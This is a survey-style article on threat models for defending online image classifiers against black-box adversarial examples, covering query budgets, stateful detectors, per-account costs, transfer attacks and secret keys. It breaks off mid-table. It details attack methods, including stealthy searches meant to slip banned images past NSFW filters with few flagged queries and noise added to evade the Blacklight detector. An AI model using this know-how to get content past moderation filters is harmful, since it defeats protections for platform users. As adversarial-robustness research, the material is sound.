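# Threat models for defences against black-box adversarial examples: query limits, secret keys and Sybil accounts

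## Image classifiers behind a query interface, and what a threat model must state

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a list, such as "panda" or "lighthouse". Almost all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers (the weights) that a training procedure has adjusted using labelled photographs. Companies sell access to classifiers as online services. A customer sends an image and receives labels, while the network stays on the company's machines. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has changed slightly so that the classifier mislabels it. Keeping the network out of reach makes such images harder to construct but not impossible, so researchers have proposed a range of defences for classifiers behind a query interface. A threat model is a written statement of what a defence assumes about the attacker,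 covering what the attacker wants, knows, has access to and can pay for.

### What counts as an adversarial example

Let f be the classifier, x an image whose true label is y, and x′ an altered copy of x. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, count x′ as an adversarial example when

f(x′) ≠ y  and  D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

D measures how far apart two images are, and ε is the perturbation limit, the largest change an attack may make. Without a limit the problem is trivial, since an attacker could paste a cat over a picture of a dog. For images, D is usually the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, so ε caps every pixel separately. The main alternative is ℓ2, the straight-line distance over all pixels. Some papers also require that the classifier labelled x correctly before the attack, and some compare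 f(x′) with f(x) instead of with the true label. These versions agree for images that the classifier labels correctly.

The best-known example is a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a photograph that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added a faint pattern of noise with ε = 0.007. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A change of that size corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, and people cannot see it. The noise came from the network's gradient, a list of slopes that gives, for every pixel, how fast the network's error J grows as that pixel's value rises. Each pixel then moved by exactly ε, up or down, whichever increased the error:

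x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y)).

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation of adversarial examples based on a linear model. If the model has n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the output by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, so tiny changes to each of the many pixels in a photograph can add up to a large change in the output.

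Carlini and colleagues admit that a limit on pixel changes is a narrow way to describe an attacker, since a real attacker may not care whether an altered image stays within 0.007 of the original. They defend the convention because it gives a precise quantity to measure, and because a classifier that fails inside the limit will almost certainly fail under looser, more realistic rules too.

### The service, and what it returns

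Goodfellow's method needs the model's weights, but a customer of an online service has only an account. Google Cloud asks new users of its Cloud Vision service to sign in, create a project and check that billing works before they send a first image. The service returns each label with a score; in one of Google Cloud's sample responses, the label "Street" has a score of about 0.87. Amazon's equivalent, AWS *DetectLabels*, accepts a JPEG or PNG file and returns label names with confidence figures, by default leaving out any label below 55%. It returns an error if the user lacks the right permissions or exceeds the throughput limit.

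Services differ in how much of the classifier's output they return, and this matters a great deal to an attacker. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes three cases: the attacker sees a probability for every class, scores for only the top few classes, or labels without scores. Its example of label-only access is photo apps that tag a user's pictures. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, found only one attack designed for services that return scores for the top few classes, although commercial services commonly do this.

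### Searching without a gradient

An attacker who sees scores can measure the slopes by experiment. Raise one pixel by a small amount h and note the score, lower it by h and note the score again, and divide the difference by 2h. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) writes this as

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h,

where f now stands for a score and eᵢ is an image that is zero everywhere except at pixel value i. *ZOO* (2017) built an attack on this idea and acknowledged that the naive version is impractical for large models. The count is easy to do. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so a single gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack needs many gradients. ZOO gets round this by working on a few randomly chosen values at a time.

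Ilyas and colleagues change all the pixels at once, in random directions:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) · Σᵢ [P(t | x + σuᵢ) − P(t | x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ.

P(t | x) is the score for the class t that the attacker wants, each of the n terms uses a fresh image uᵢ of random noise, and σ sets the strength of the noise. A noise pattern gets a positive weight in the sum if adding it raises the score and a negative weight if adding it lowers the score, so ĝ points roughly in the direction that increases the score. The attacker moves the image a short way in that direction, clips any pixel that differs from the original by more than ε, and repeats the process. Ilyas and colleagues used σ = 0.001 and 50 noisy samples for each estimate, far fewer than half a million.

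Many attacks skip the estimate. They try a random change and keep it only if the score moves the right way. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes this rule as common among current query-based attacks.

Hiding the scores slows these attacks but doesn't prevent them. Ilyas and colleagues replace a missing score by sending many noisy copies of the image and measuring how often the target label comes back. This share works as a rough score because noise rarely changes the label of an image deep inside the target class, but changes it half the time near the edge. They tested their attacks on one ImageNet classifier at ε = 0.05, with randomly chosen target classes. With every score visible, the attack succeeded on 99.2% of images, with a median of 11,550 queries. With only the top score visible, it succeeded on 93.6%, with a median of 49,624. With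 only the label visible, it succeeded on 90%, but the median rose to 2.7 million.

There is also a way to use labels without estimating any slope. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, which runs backwards compared with the methods above. It starts from an image that already has the wrong label and is nowhere near the original: plain random noise if any wrong label will do, or a photograph of the target class if the attacker wants a particular one. Each round has two moves:

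1. Shift the current image slightly in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same, and ask the service whether the label is still wrong.
2. If it is, move a little towards the original and ask again.

The attacker keeps moves that leave the label wrong and discards the others. The image slides along the boundary between two classes and gets closer to the original. The attacker adjusts the step length so that about half of the sideways moves survive, and shortens the steps if far fewer do. In one run, Brendel and colleagues started with a picture of a dalmatian and moved it towards a picture of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only the cat, but the network still classified the image as a dalmatian. Running the attack until it stopped improving took about 1.2 million queries on average for the network ResNet-50.

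Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial models from Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities, using only the name each model returned. These models were harder to attack than the research networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise, but most were close to indistinguishable from the originals.

Both kinds of search send the server long runs of nearly identical images, and it is hard to see how they could avoid this entirely. A slope is a local quantity, so the images used to measure it have to be close together. A boundary walk starts each step from the last image it kept, and its steps shrink in proportion to the remaining distance. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) reports distances for CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. In the label-only slope attack at its default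 settings, the noisy copies lay at an average ℓ2 distance of 0.032 from the image they surrounded. For 99.9% of ordinary photographs in the collection, the average distance to the 50 nearest neighbours was above 5.069, more than 150 times as large.

A defence can only use that gap if it remembers earlier queries. Most defences do not. They are stateless, meaning that they judge each image on its own, for instance with a network retrained to resist small changes. A stateful defence stores past queries and compares new ones with them. (AWS calls DetectLabels a "stateless" operation, but the word describes the interface, and an operator can still log and compare requests behind it.)

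### White-box, grey-box and black-box

Papers use the terms for an attacker's knowledge inconsistently. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks in computer vision, uses white-box for complete knowledge of the network's architecture and weights, black-box for an attacker who sees only inputs and outputs, and grey-box for anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Some authors add a no-box level, where the attacker cannot even send queries. But *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) notes that much of the black-box literature also lets the attacker know the architecture, which makes the attacker grey-box by the survey's definition. A reader therefore has to check how much the attacker knows in each paper that uses the term "black-box".

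The words also describe knowledge of the model, but a defence usually adds something to the model, such as a filter, a detector or a random element. Whether the attacker knows about this addition is a separate matter. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in security engineering, only the key should need to stay secret.

Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, f(x′) ≠ y. A targeted attack needs one particular label, f(x′) = t, which is harder. For example, someone trying to get a banned picture past a content filter needs the filter to label it as allowed.

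These differences make published success rates hard to compare. *GuidedRay* (2026) and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) both describe attackers who see only the top label. In *GuidedRay* the attacker has to reach a preset class within a fixed number of queries and holds at least one sample image of that class, while the attacker in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack* needs only some wrong label. A higher success rate for one would be weak evidence that it is the better method. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and other physical systems, states that success rates are meaningful only under a defined threat model and that readers cannot compare them directly across threat models. Suya and colleagues found that a published attack's apparent advantage over an older one did not hold when they gave the older attack the same resources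 (models of the attacker's own to practise on).

### The parts of a threat model

Carlini and colleagues divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. They argue that a defence needs one because scientific claims must be falsifiable. Without a threat model, the defence's designer can dismiss any successful attack by saying the attacker was too strong, or a critic can count any successful attack against the defence, even though an attacker with no limits always wins. Attacks must also stay within the threat model. If a defence is claimed to resist changes up to an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, an attack that uses larger changes has not broken it.

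For a classifier behind a query interface, the three headings need splitting further. The right-hand column shows how Chen and colleagues filled in each part for their stateful defence.

| Part | What it has to state | Chen and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | Any wrong label or a chosen one; the distance D and the limit ε | A chosen label, ℓ∞ distance below 0.05 |
| Output seen | All scores, the top few, or the label | The label |
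| Queries | How many the attacker may send | Any number |
| Knowledge of the design | Architecture, training data, whether a defence is running and how it works | Tests with attackers who ignore the detector and with attackers who know about it |
| Secrets | Which values the operator hides | The weights |
| Accounts | How many, and what gets one closed | As many as the attacker will pay for; each detection closes one |
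| Time and money | Fees, computing, hours | The cost of opening each account, such as a fee or a valid phone number |

Papers leave out the lower rows most often. Accounts hardly matter to a stateless defence, which ignores who sent an image, but they may decide whether a stateful defence works. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) allows for an attacker who spreads queries over several accounts and mixes them with innocent ones. Time, by contrast, is easy to give too much weight. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) warns that a defence which lengthens an attack from one second to ten has not made the classifier more robust.

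Whether Chen and colleagues' system is "robust to black-box attacks" depends on how many accounts the attacker can open and how the attack uses queries. They ran the unmodified slope attack and Boundary Attack against it, and each found an adversarial example every time. However, the Boundary Attack triggered 288 detections along the way and the slope attack 6,377, and the attacker loses an account with each detection. The system is therefore robust to these two attacks only if the attacker cannot open that many accounts, for example if they are limited to ten. An attacker who works out the altered image on their own model and submits only the finished picture produces no run of similar queries to detect, and Chen and colleagues state that their defence cannot stop such an attack.

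## What a query budget counts, and which attacks it does not limit

A query budget is the number of queries an attacker may send, or can afford to send, before an attack counts as a failure. Researchers nearly always set a separate budget for each adversarial example, so an attack fails on a photograph when that photograph's budget runs out. Companies instead cap what one account can send in a minute or a day, close accounts that break the rules, and charge for each request. Converting one kind of limit into another requires assumptions, mostly about how many accounts the attacker has and how long they are willing to wait.

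### Counting per image, per day, per account and in money

Per-image query budgets vary widely between papers. Ilyas and colleagues stopped their score-based attack at 1 million queries. Chen and colleagues allowed the slope attack 5 million in one experiment, and each run of the Boundary Attack 200,000 elsewhere in the same study. In *PubDef*, Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) tested their classifier against an attack with 100 queries and then with 1,000. A paper could call a defence "robust to query attacks" after testing it at any of these budgets.

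Under a rate limit, the number of queries per image determines how long an attack takes. In 2019, according to Chen and colleagues, Google's Cloud Vision service accepted 1,800 queries a minute from each user. At that rate, the label-only attack of Ilyas and colleagues, which needs a median of 2.7 million queries, takes 25 hours. The social network X allows an account 2,400 posts a day, so an attacker who had to test images by posting them there would need 1,125 days, or about three years, for the same attack. The query budget per image is the same in both cases, but the attack is practical from a single account only against Cloud Vision.

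A service's fees can also be used to convert a query budget into money. In 2018 the company Clarifai gave users 2,500 free predictions from its detector of "not safe for work" (NSFW) images, then charged at least $2.40 per 1,000. Ilyas and colleagues calculated that an attack with a million queries would cost about $2,400.

A stateful defence can also create a budget where the operator has set none. Chen and colleagues estimated how much time or money an attacker would need to get past their detector from one account without ever triggering it. Their most effective attack, which used a second neural network to disguise each query, triggered 97 detections per adversarial example. If the operator deletes each stored query after 100 hours, an attacker who waits for the history to clear before each detection would occur needs 97 × 100 hours, which is over a year. If the operator instead keeps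 each user's last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones by sending 10,000 unrelated images each time. That takes about 970,000 queries. Google charged $1.50 per 1,000 at the time, so the attack would cost about $1,500, compared with about $20 without a detector.

Both sums assume that the attacker knows exactly when a detection is coming, which favours the attacker, and uses only one account, which favours the defender.

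### The three settings of 2018

Before 2018, a targeted attack on an ImageNet classifier took millions of queries. Ilyas and colleagues argued that real services were harder to attack than the usual black-box model suggested, and defined three settings: query-limited (all scores visible), partial-information (only the top few scores visible) and label-only. The median number of queries was 11,550, 49,624 and 2.7 million respectively, and most of the gap is explained by how each attack uses its queries.

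An attacker who sees all the scores and has a budget of L queries can take L/N steps, where N is the number of queries the attacker uses for each gradient estimate. At 50 queries per estimate, the median of 11,550 queries amounts to 231 steps.

An attacker with partial information may have no score to raise at the start. If the attacker wants a photograph of skiers to be classified as "dog", that label won't be among the top classes returned for the unaltered photograph. Ilyas and colleagues therefore began with a photograph of a dog. They first let it differ from the skiing photograph by up to 0.5 at any pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1), then gradually tightened this limit towards 0.05. Each time they tightened it, they adjusted the image to raise the score for "dog" before tightening it again, so that the label stayed on the returned list.

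The label-only attack follows the same procedure but has to estimate each missing score from the labels of 50 noisy copies of the input. One estimate of the slope then takes 50 × 50 = 2,500 queries. Multiplying the partial-information attack's median query count by 50 gives about 2.5 million, close to the 2.7 million that Ilyas and colleagues measured, so almost all the extra queries came from estimating the scores. Hiding the scores looked like a stronger defence than it was, because an attack that didn't need these estimates would avoid the extra queries.

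Ilyas and colleagues then attacked Google Cloud Vision. The service had thousands of labels but no public list of them, and it returned a varying number of labels for each image, with "confidence scores" that did not behave like probabilities. Starting from a photograph of a dog, they produced an image that looked like a photograph of skiers. The service labelled it "dog" with a score of 91%, though it also returned "snow" at 84%. The perturbation limit was ε = 0.1, twice the limit in their ImageNet tests. They described the attack as the first targeted one on the service.

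### How far the counts have fallen

Later label-only attacks eliminated most of the polling. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) compared several label-only attacks on the same ImageNet network, ResNet-50, counting any wrong label as a success. To reach a median ℓ2 distance of 10, the Boundary Attack needed 4,555 queries and HopSkipJump, a successor that estimates slopes near the boundary, needed 1,752. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 (about 0.03), HopSkipJump needed 3,591 and RayS, an attack from 2020, needed 328.

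RayS needs few queries because it searches a much smaller space. It changes every pixel value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to find the sign of each change. It starts with all plus signs, flips the signs in a block of pixels, and keeps the flip if the image now crosses into a wrong class at a smaller distance.

DPAttack, the attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improves on RayS mainly by starting from a better pattern. It splits the photograph into frequencies, from smooth shading to fine texture, and draws random noise that is strongest in the frequencies where the photograph varies most. Classifiers tend to be most sensitive in those frequencies. Building the pattern takes no queries, and on ResNet-50 the pattern reached a wrong label at a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.069, compared with 0.533 for RayS's starting pattern. The perturbation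 limit in the tests was 0.05, so DPAttack usually starts close to it. It then flips signs in patches that follow the starting pattern, whereas RayS uses a fixed grid.

The table gives the share of images on which three attacks succeeded against ResNet-50 at different query budgets. ADBA is the strongest of the earlier attacks in the comparison.

| Queries allowed per image | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
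| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2% | 3.5% | 39.5% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With 5,000 queries the three attacks are equally successful, and with 20 only DPAttack is worth running. An operator who capped queries at 100 per image would have stopped three-quarters of RayS attacks but only a third of DPAttack's. (An operator would also need some way of telling that 100 different queries concern the same image, which is what a stateful defence tries to do.)

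With a budget of 5,000 queries, successful attacks took a median of 263 queries for RayS, 102 for ADBA and 39 for DPAttack. Because these medians leave out failed attacks, a method can have a low median and still fail on most images. HopSkipJump's median in the same test was 149, but it succeeded on only 21% of the images. DPAttack's average was 180, far above its median, because a minority of images took many more queries than the rest.

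DPAttack is more safely compared with RayS, which had the same goal on the same network. The median number of queries fell by a factor of about seven between the two. The 2.7 million queries of 2018 are about 70,000 times DPAttack's 39, but that ratio doesn't measure how much attacks have improved. Ilyas and colleagues required a particular, randomly chosen label, while DPAttack only has to produce a wrong one, and the networks were also different.

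DPAttack is much less effective against classifiers trained to resist small changes. With 1,000 queries, it succeeded on 48.5% of images against one such ImageNet network and on 21% against one trained on CIFAR-10. Once the budget exceeds a few hundred queries, the classifier's training affects this attack's success more than the size of the budget does.

Query fees are no longer a defence against an attacker who accepts any wrong label. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports tests of DPAttack on four commercial image-labelling services, from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. With ε = 0.05, the attack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, with medians of 21 to 23 queries. At Google's 2019 price of $1.50 per 1,000 queries, 21 queries cost about three cents, and they would cost about 30 cents if the price were ten times as high. The label-only attack of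 2018 would cost $4,050 at the 2019 price.

There is some reason to discount the commercial results, because a service with thousands of overlapping labels is an easy target for an untargeted attack. Google's service labelled the altered skiing photograph both "dog" and "dog like mammal", and a swap between two such labels might count as a success. Tests by Debenedetti and colleagues on a commercial detector suggest that a label for banned content is harder to escape.

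Short attacks also leave a stateful defence with fewer queries to compare. But *Blacklight* (2020), which introduced a defence of that name, reports that the defence often detects an attack after a handful of queries, when the attack would need several thousand to succeed. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* tested DPAttack and six older attacks against a classifier protected by Blacklight. The older attacks were first detected after 2 to 11 queries. Ordinary DPAttack was detected on 76.5% of images, after about 20 queries. When random noise was added to each DPAttack query, Blacklight detected none of the attacks, and 43% of them succeeded within 100 queries. DPAttack therefore needed the noise as well as a low query count to get past the defence.

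### When some queries cost more than others

All of these counts treat one query as being as good as another. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that this is unrealistic for a classifier whose job is to block something. Someone who uploads a holiday photograph to a social network draws no attention, but someone who uploads pornography may lose the account. They call a query flagged if the classifier puts it in a class that the operator filters out, whatever the picture really shows. (The classifier itself does this flagging, with no comparison of past queries.) The attacker's cost is then

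cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total counts all queries, c₀ is the base cost of a query, Q_flagged counts the flagged ones and c_flagged is the extra cost of each of those.

Existing attacks do badly by this measure. When Debenedetti and colleagues treated the original class as the banned one, between 50% and 84% of the queries in the attacks they tested were flagged. These attacks work along the boundary between two classes, and about half of their queries fall on the banned side.

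An attacker can avoid some flagged queries by making more queries in total. Suppose the attacker has a banned picture and an altered version that the filter accepts, and wants to find the point on the line between them where the label flips. If the line is divided into 10,000 steps, a binary search, which halves the remaining interval each time, takes about 14 queries, and the filter flags roughly seven of them. Starting from the accepted end and moving one step at a time may take up to 10,000 queries, but only the last is flagged. A compromise is to take strides of 100 steps until a query is flagged, then go back and search the last stride step by step. This takes at most about 200 queries, with two flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues took the idea from a classic puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

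This worked well for RayS in an attack on a commercial NSFW detector with 200 images. To bring the median change down to 32/255, ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, while the stealthy version needed 311, 79 of them flagged. The stealthy version is the worse attack if every query costs the same, but under the cost formula it becomes the better one once the extra charge for a flagged query exceeds about 0.9 times the base cost.

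The real ratio is probably far higher. Under its published policy, Meta restricts an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while users can upload up to 1,000 photos to an album. From this and similar rules at X, Debenedetti and colleagues guess that one flagged query hurts an attacker as much as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary ones. At seven flagged queries per account, the stealthy attack would use up about 12 accounts and ordinary RayS about 25. These account figures are calculated from Meta's policy. The experiment used another company's detector, and nobody lost an account because that company sells access to the detector and expects customers to send it such images.

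The attack also had to make quite visible changes to the images. Its limit of 32/255, about 0.125, is well above what the same attack needs against research networks. Debenedetti and colleagues attribute this to rounding. A real service accepts only 8-bit images, so the smallest possible change to a pixel value is 1/255, and many published attacks depend on much finer adjustments. Query counts from research networks may therefore make an untested attack look more effective than it would be against a real service.

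For attacks that measure distance by ℓ2, stealth requires far more extra queries. HopSkipJump uses over 90% of its queries to check which side of the boundary random nearby points fall on, and there is no obvious way to do this without landing on the flagged side half the time. Debenedetti and colleagues replaced this step with an older, slower method that can use the one-step-at-a-time search. Flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8, but unflagged ones rose by a factor of at least 350.

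Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that unflagged queries are not free either. They estimate that stealthy HopSkipJump sends about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. On X, if ten violations cost an account, the 100 flagged queries use up 10 accounts. At 2,400 posts a day, the million unflagged ones fill the daily allowance of about 400. (An attacker could also use one account for 400 days, so this is as much a cost in time as in accounts.)

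Their alternative lets the attacker count a flagged query as any number c of unflagged ones. The search then splits the remaining interval in the proportion 1 : c, with the short piece at the accepted end. When c = 1 this is a binary search, and as c grows without limit it becomes the one-step-at-a-time search. At c = 1,000, the total count for an ordinary binary search was about 2.5 times as high as for this search. To estimate the slope, they move the random points away from the boundary into the accepted region, so that fewer are flagged, and give the flagged answers more weight to make up for their rarity.

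The benefit of these changes depends on how much more of the budget a flagged query uses than an ordinary one. When a flagged query used twice as much and the total budget was 10,000 units, the changes reduced HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance on one network from 2.24 to 2.13, which hardly matters. When it used 1,000 times as much and the budget was 250,000 units, the distance fell from 23.72 to 12.28. An attacker therefore needs a fair idea of how the operator punishes violations before choosing how to search.

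*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evasion attacks, calls stealthy attacks a promising start but argues that a few hundred flagged queries are still more than enough to alert a defender. That seems right if somebody at the company looks at the flags, but it is less clear if the platform receives millions of violations a day or the attacker spreads the queries over several accounts.

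### Transfer attacks

A query budget also does not limit transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes an adversarial example on their own model, called the surrogate, then sends it to the service in a single query. This often works because networks trained for the same task tend to make the same mistakes, even when their architectures differ.

The drawback of transfer attacks is their lower success rate, especially when the attacker needs a particular label. Ilyas and colleagues cite an earlier attack on Clarifai's service in which 18% of the targeted examples transferred. Chen and colleagues measured success rates on CIFAR-10 and gave the attacker an advantage by training the surrogate on the same photographs as the target. When any wrong label would do, the one-step gradient method that produced the panda example in 2014 fooled the undefended target 73.8% of the time, and a stronger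 gradient attack fooled it 59.1% of the time. The stronger attack's success rate fell to 18.8% when it had to produce a chosen label.

To cover this gap, Chen and colleagues proposed combining their detector with ensemble adversarial training, in which the defender generates adversarial examples on several fixed models with different architectures and adds them, correctly labelled, to the training data. After this training, the success rates fell from 73.8% to 14.4%, from 59.1% to 16.4%, and from 18.8% to 1%. But the classifier's error rate on unaltered photographs rose from 7.8% to 14.6%. The classifier also still needed the detector, because the Boundary Attack succeeded against it on 95% of images within 200,000 queries.

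Sitawarin and colleagues tried to get the protection with less loss of accuracy by assuming a weaker attacker. Their attacker can download every public model for the task and run any known transfer attack on it, but cannot train a model or send long series of queries. This leaves a finite list of attacks, 264 for the 24 public models and 11 attack methods they considered, and the defender can train against them directly. They found that training against all of them was unnecessary. For CIFAR-10 they used a single attack method and four source models, one from each of four groups trained in different ways. Adding more source models raised accuracy under attack by about one percentage point and lowered ordinary accuracy by about as much.

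The resulting classifier, PubDef, labelled 62% of ImageNet pictures correctly under the strongest of the 264 attacks. The best comparable network with conventional adversarial training, which uses attacks against the network itself, scored 36%, and an undefended network scored 0%. On unaltered pictures PubDef scored 78%, two points below the undefended network. PubDef was trained on at most four of the 264 attacks, but its worst-case accuracy was only 1.7 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 7.6 points lower on ImageNet against the unseen attacks than against those used in training. Sitawarin and colleagues take this to mean that transfer attacks are more alike than researchers had assumed.

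Accuracy is 62% when the attacker uses one combination for every picture. An attacker allowed a few dozen queries could submit a different candidate for the same picture each time and would need only one to work, so accuracy would probably be lower. All those candidates would lie within ε of the same photograph, so a stateful defence might detect them.

Sitawarin and colleagues show that PubDef is fragile outside its threat model. An attacker with the weights can reduce its accuracy to 0%. On CIFAR-10, the score-based attack Square reduced it from 96.1% to 55.2% with 100 queries and to 8.8% with 1,000. Adding random noise to each input, a defence that others had proposed against query attacks, raised accuracy under 1,000 queries to 79.8% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 88.9%. PubDef also gives no assurance against a well-funded attacker who trains a private surrogate. If that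 attacker gets the training labels by querying the target, those queries count against the budget, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that some would be flagged. An attacker who gets training data elsewhere does not need those queries.

PubDef relies on another system to stop long series of queries, and Chen and colleagues' detector relies on the classifier's training to resist transfer attacks. Combining the two kinds of defence therefore makes sense, but a test of the combination should include an attacker who uses a few queries to improve a transfer attack.

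### A surrogate built from scattered queries

Chen and colleagues tried an attack of this sort, which they call the hybrid surrogate attack. The attacker doesn't attempt to copy the whole classifier, only its behaviour around one photograph. The steps are:

1. Add strong noise to the photograph many times over, so that the copies are too different from each other to look like an attack, and ask the service for their labels.
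2. Make further copies with very faint noise. Don't send these; assume they have the same label as the original.
3. Train a small network on both sets.
4. Compute an adversarial example on this network, pushing well past its boundary to improve the odds of transfer, and submit it.

The attack used 8,192 queries per image and succeeded 14% of the time. It triggered 82 detections, while the other attacks on the same detector triggered about three to eight times as many. These figures are for untargeted attacks. The targeted version failed because random noise rarely produced an image of the target class to learn from. Chen and colleagues also gave the attacker the noise strength needed to avoid most detections, which a real attacker would have to find out. The success rate was 5% against the classifier with ensemble adversarial training.

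The hybrid attack triggers few detections per successful attempt, but most attempts fail. At a 14% success rate, an attacker needs about seven attempts, or some 58,500 queries, for each success. If failed attempts trigger as many detections as successful ones, that is nearly 600 detections per adversarial example, twice the 288 of the unmodified Boundary Attack. The hybrid attack is therefore not yet an efficient way around a query budget or a detector. It does show that useful queries need not be near-copies of each other, and Chen and colleagues suggest that choosing the noisy copies more cleverly than at random might improve the attack.

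### Waiting for an ordinary mistake

The attack that needs the fewest queries is to send unaltered photographs until the classifier makes a mistake. A classifier that is right 92% of the time is wrong on 8% of images, so the first error comes after an average of 1/0.08 = 12.5 images. Chen and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 classifier had this accuracy, give the figure as 13. If the errors are independent, the chance of finding at least one in 13 tries is 66%, and it takes 36 tries to reach 95%. No query limit that left the service usable would prevent this attack, and a stateful defence would not detect it because the photographs are unrelated to each other.

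Whether this counts as an attack depends on the attacker's goal in the threat model. An unmodified photograph that the classifier gets wrong is not an adversarial example, and someone who needs one specific picture to pass a filter gains nothing from knowing that other pictures pass. But a spammer with a thousand interchangeable banned pictures can use any one that passes.

The penalty for flagged queries also matters here. Suppose a filter misses 8% of banned pictures and the platform restricts an account at the seventh violation. A spammer who submits unaltered banned pictures then has a 44% chance of getting one through before the account is restricted.

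## Kerckhoffs's principle and the attacker's knowledge of the defence

How far an attacker gets with a given number of queries depends partly on what they know about the defence. An attacker who is unaware that a service compares new queries with stored ones may lose one account after another without learning why, but could disguise each query if they knew. Operators therefore have a reason to keep their defences secret, but security engineers usually advise against relying on secrecy, for reasons that come from the history of ciphers.

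### From ciphers to classifiers

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, set out six requirements for military ciphers in 1883. One of them, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, was that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that it could fall into enemy hands without harm. Another was that the correspondents must be able to change the key whenever they liked. Together, these requirements let an army that loses a cipher device to the enemy keep using the same system with a new key.

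Claude Shannon used the same idea in his 1949 paper on secrecy systems, where he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He expected the objection that codebreakers often don't know the system, and gave two answers. A codebreaker who is unsure which of several systems is in use can treat the choice as part of the key. The assumption is also realistic, though pessimistic, because the enemy will probably discover the system eventually.

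Shannon's first answer suggests that hiding a design gives little protection by itself. If an operator secretly picks one of nine published defences at random, an attacker who tries the best attack on each in turn does about nine times the work. A random 128-bit key, by contrast, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try.

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers. In their view it is unreasonable to assume that a defence's algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker has only black-box access. The full argument runs as follows:

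1. The design of a defence leaks, or attackers guess it.
2. Replacing a leaked design is expensive.
3. Replacing a leaked key is cheap.
4. The operator should therefore use a defence that stays secure as long as the key does.

The premise about leaks holds well for designs, since anyone can read about a published defence, but less well for a network's weights. A model on a company's own server is much harder to copy than one in a mobile app, which is stored on the customer's phone. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which 41% of the mobile apps that used machine learning did nothing to protect their models.

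A defence whose design has leaked is harder to replace if it is part of the network. Replacing ensemble adversarial training with another method, for example, means training and testing the network again. A stateful detector runs beside the classifier, so the operator can swap it without changing the weights, but a better detector may not exist.

Some secret keys are harder to replace than others. The detector Blacklight mixes a salt, a random value, into the hashes it stores for each query, and its operator can draw a new salt instantly. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) describes a classifier that uses a key to transform each image before it enters the network. The network has to be trained on images transformed with that key, so changing the key means retraining the network.

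The weights fit Kerckhoffs's argument least well, because a black-box threat model assumes that they stay secret, like a key, but they are much harder to replace. If they are stolen, the operator can only train a new network. Even that may not help much, because the thief can use the old weights as the surrogate in a transfer attack on the new network.

### Which secrets a defence may keep

Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may hide a small amount of information, as cryptographers hide keys, but they put the burden of justification on the defender. A legitimate secret should generally meet at least two conditions:

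- It must be easy to replace, meaning that there is an efficient way to generate a new secret if the old one leaks.
- It must be impossible to extract, meaning that an attacker who can query the system learns nothing about the secret.

Random values that the defence draws afresh for each query meet both conditions, provided the defence still works when attackers know the distribution they come from. A single random vector r that the defence adds to every set of scores does not. If the attacker can work out the expected scores f(x), they subtract them from the observed ones:

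(f(x) + r) − f(x) = r.

An attacker can find the secret vector with one query. If the operator drew a new vector, the attacker would need only one more query to find it.

The table applies the two conditions to the secrets discussed so far.

| Secret | Easy to replace? | Safe from queries? |
| --- | --- | --- |
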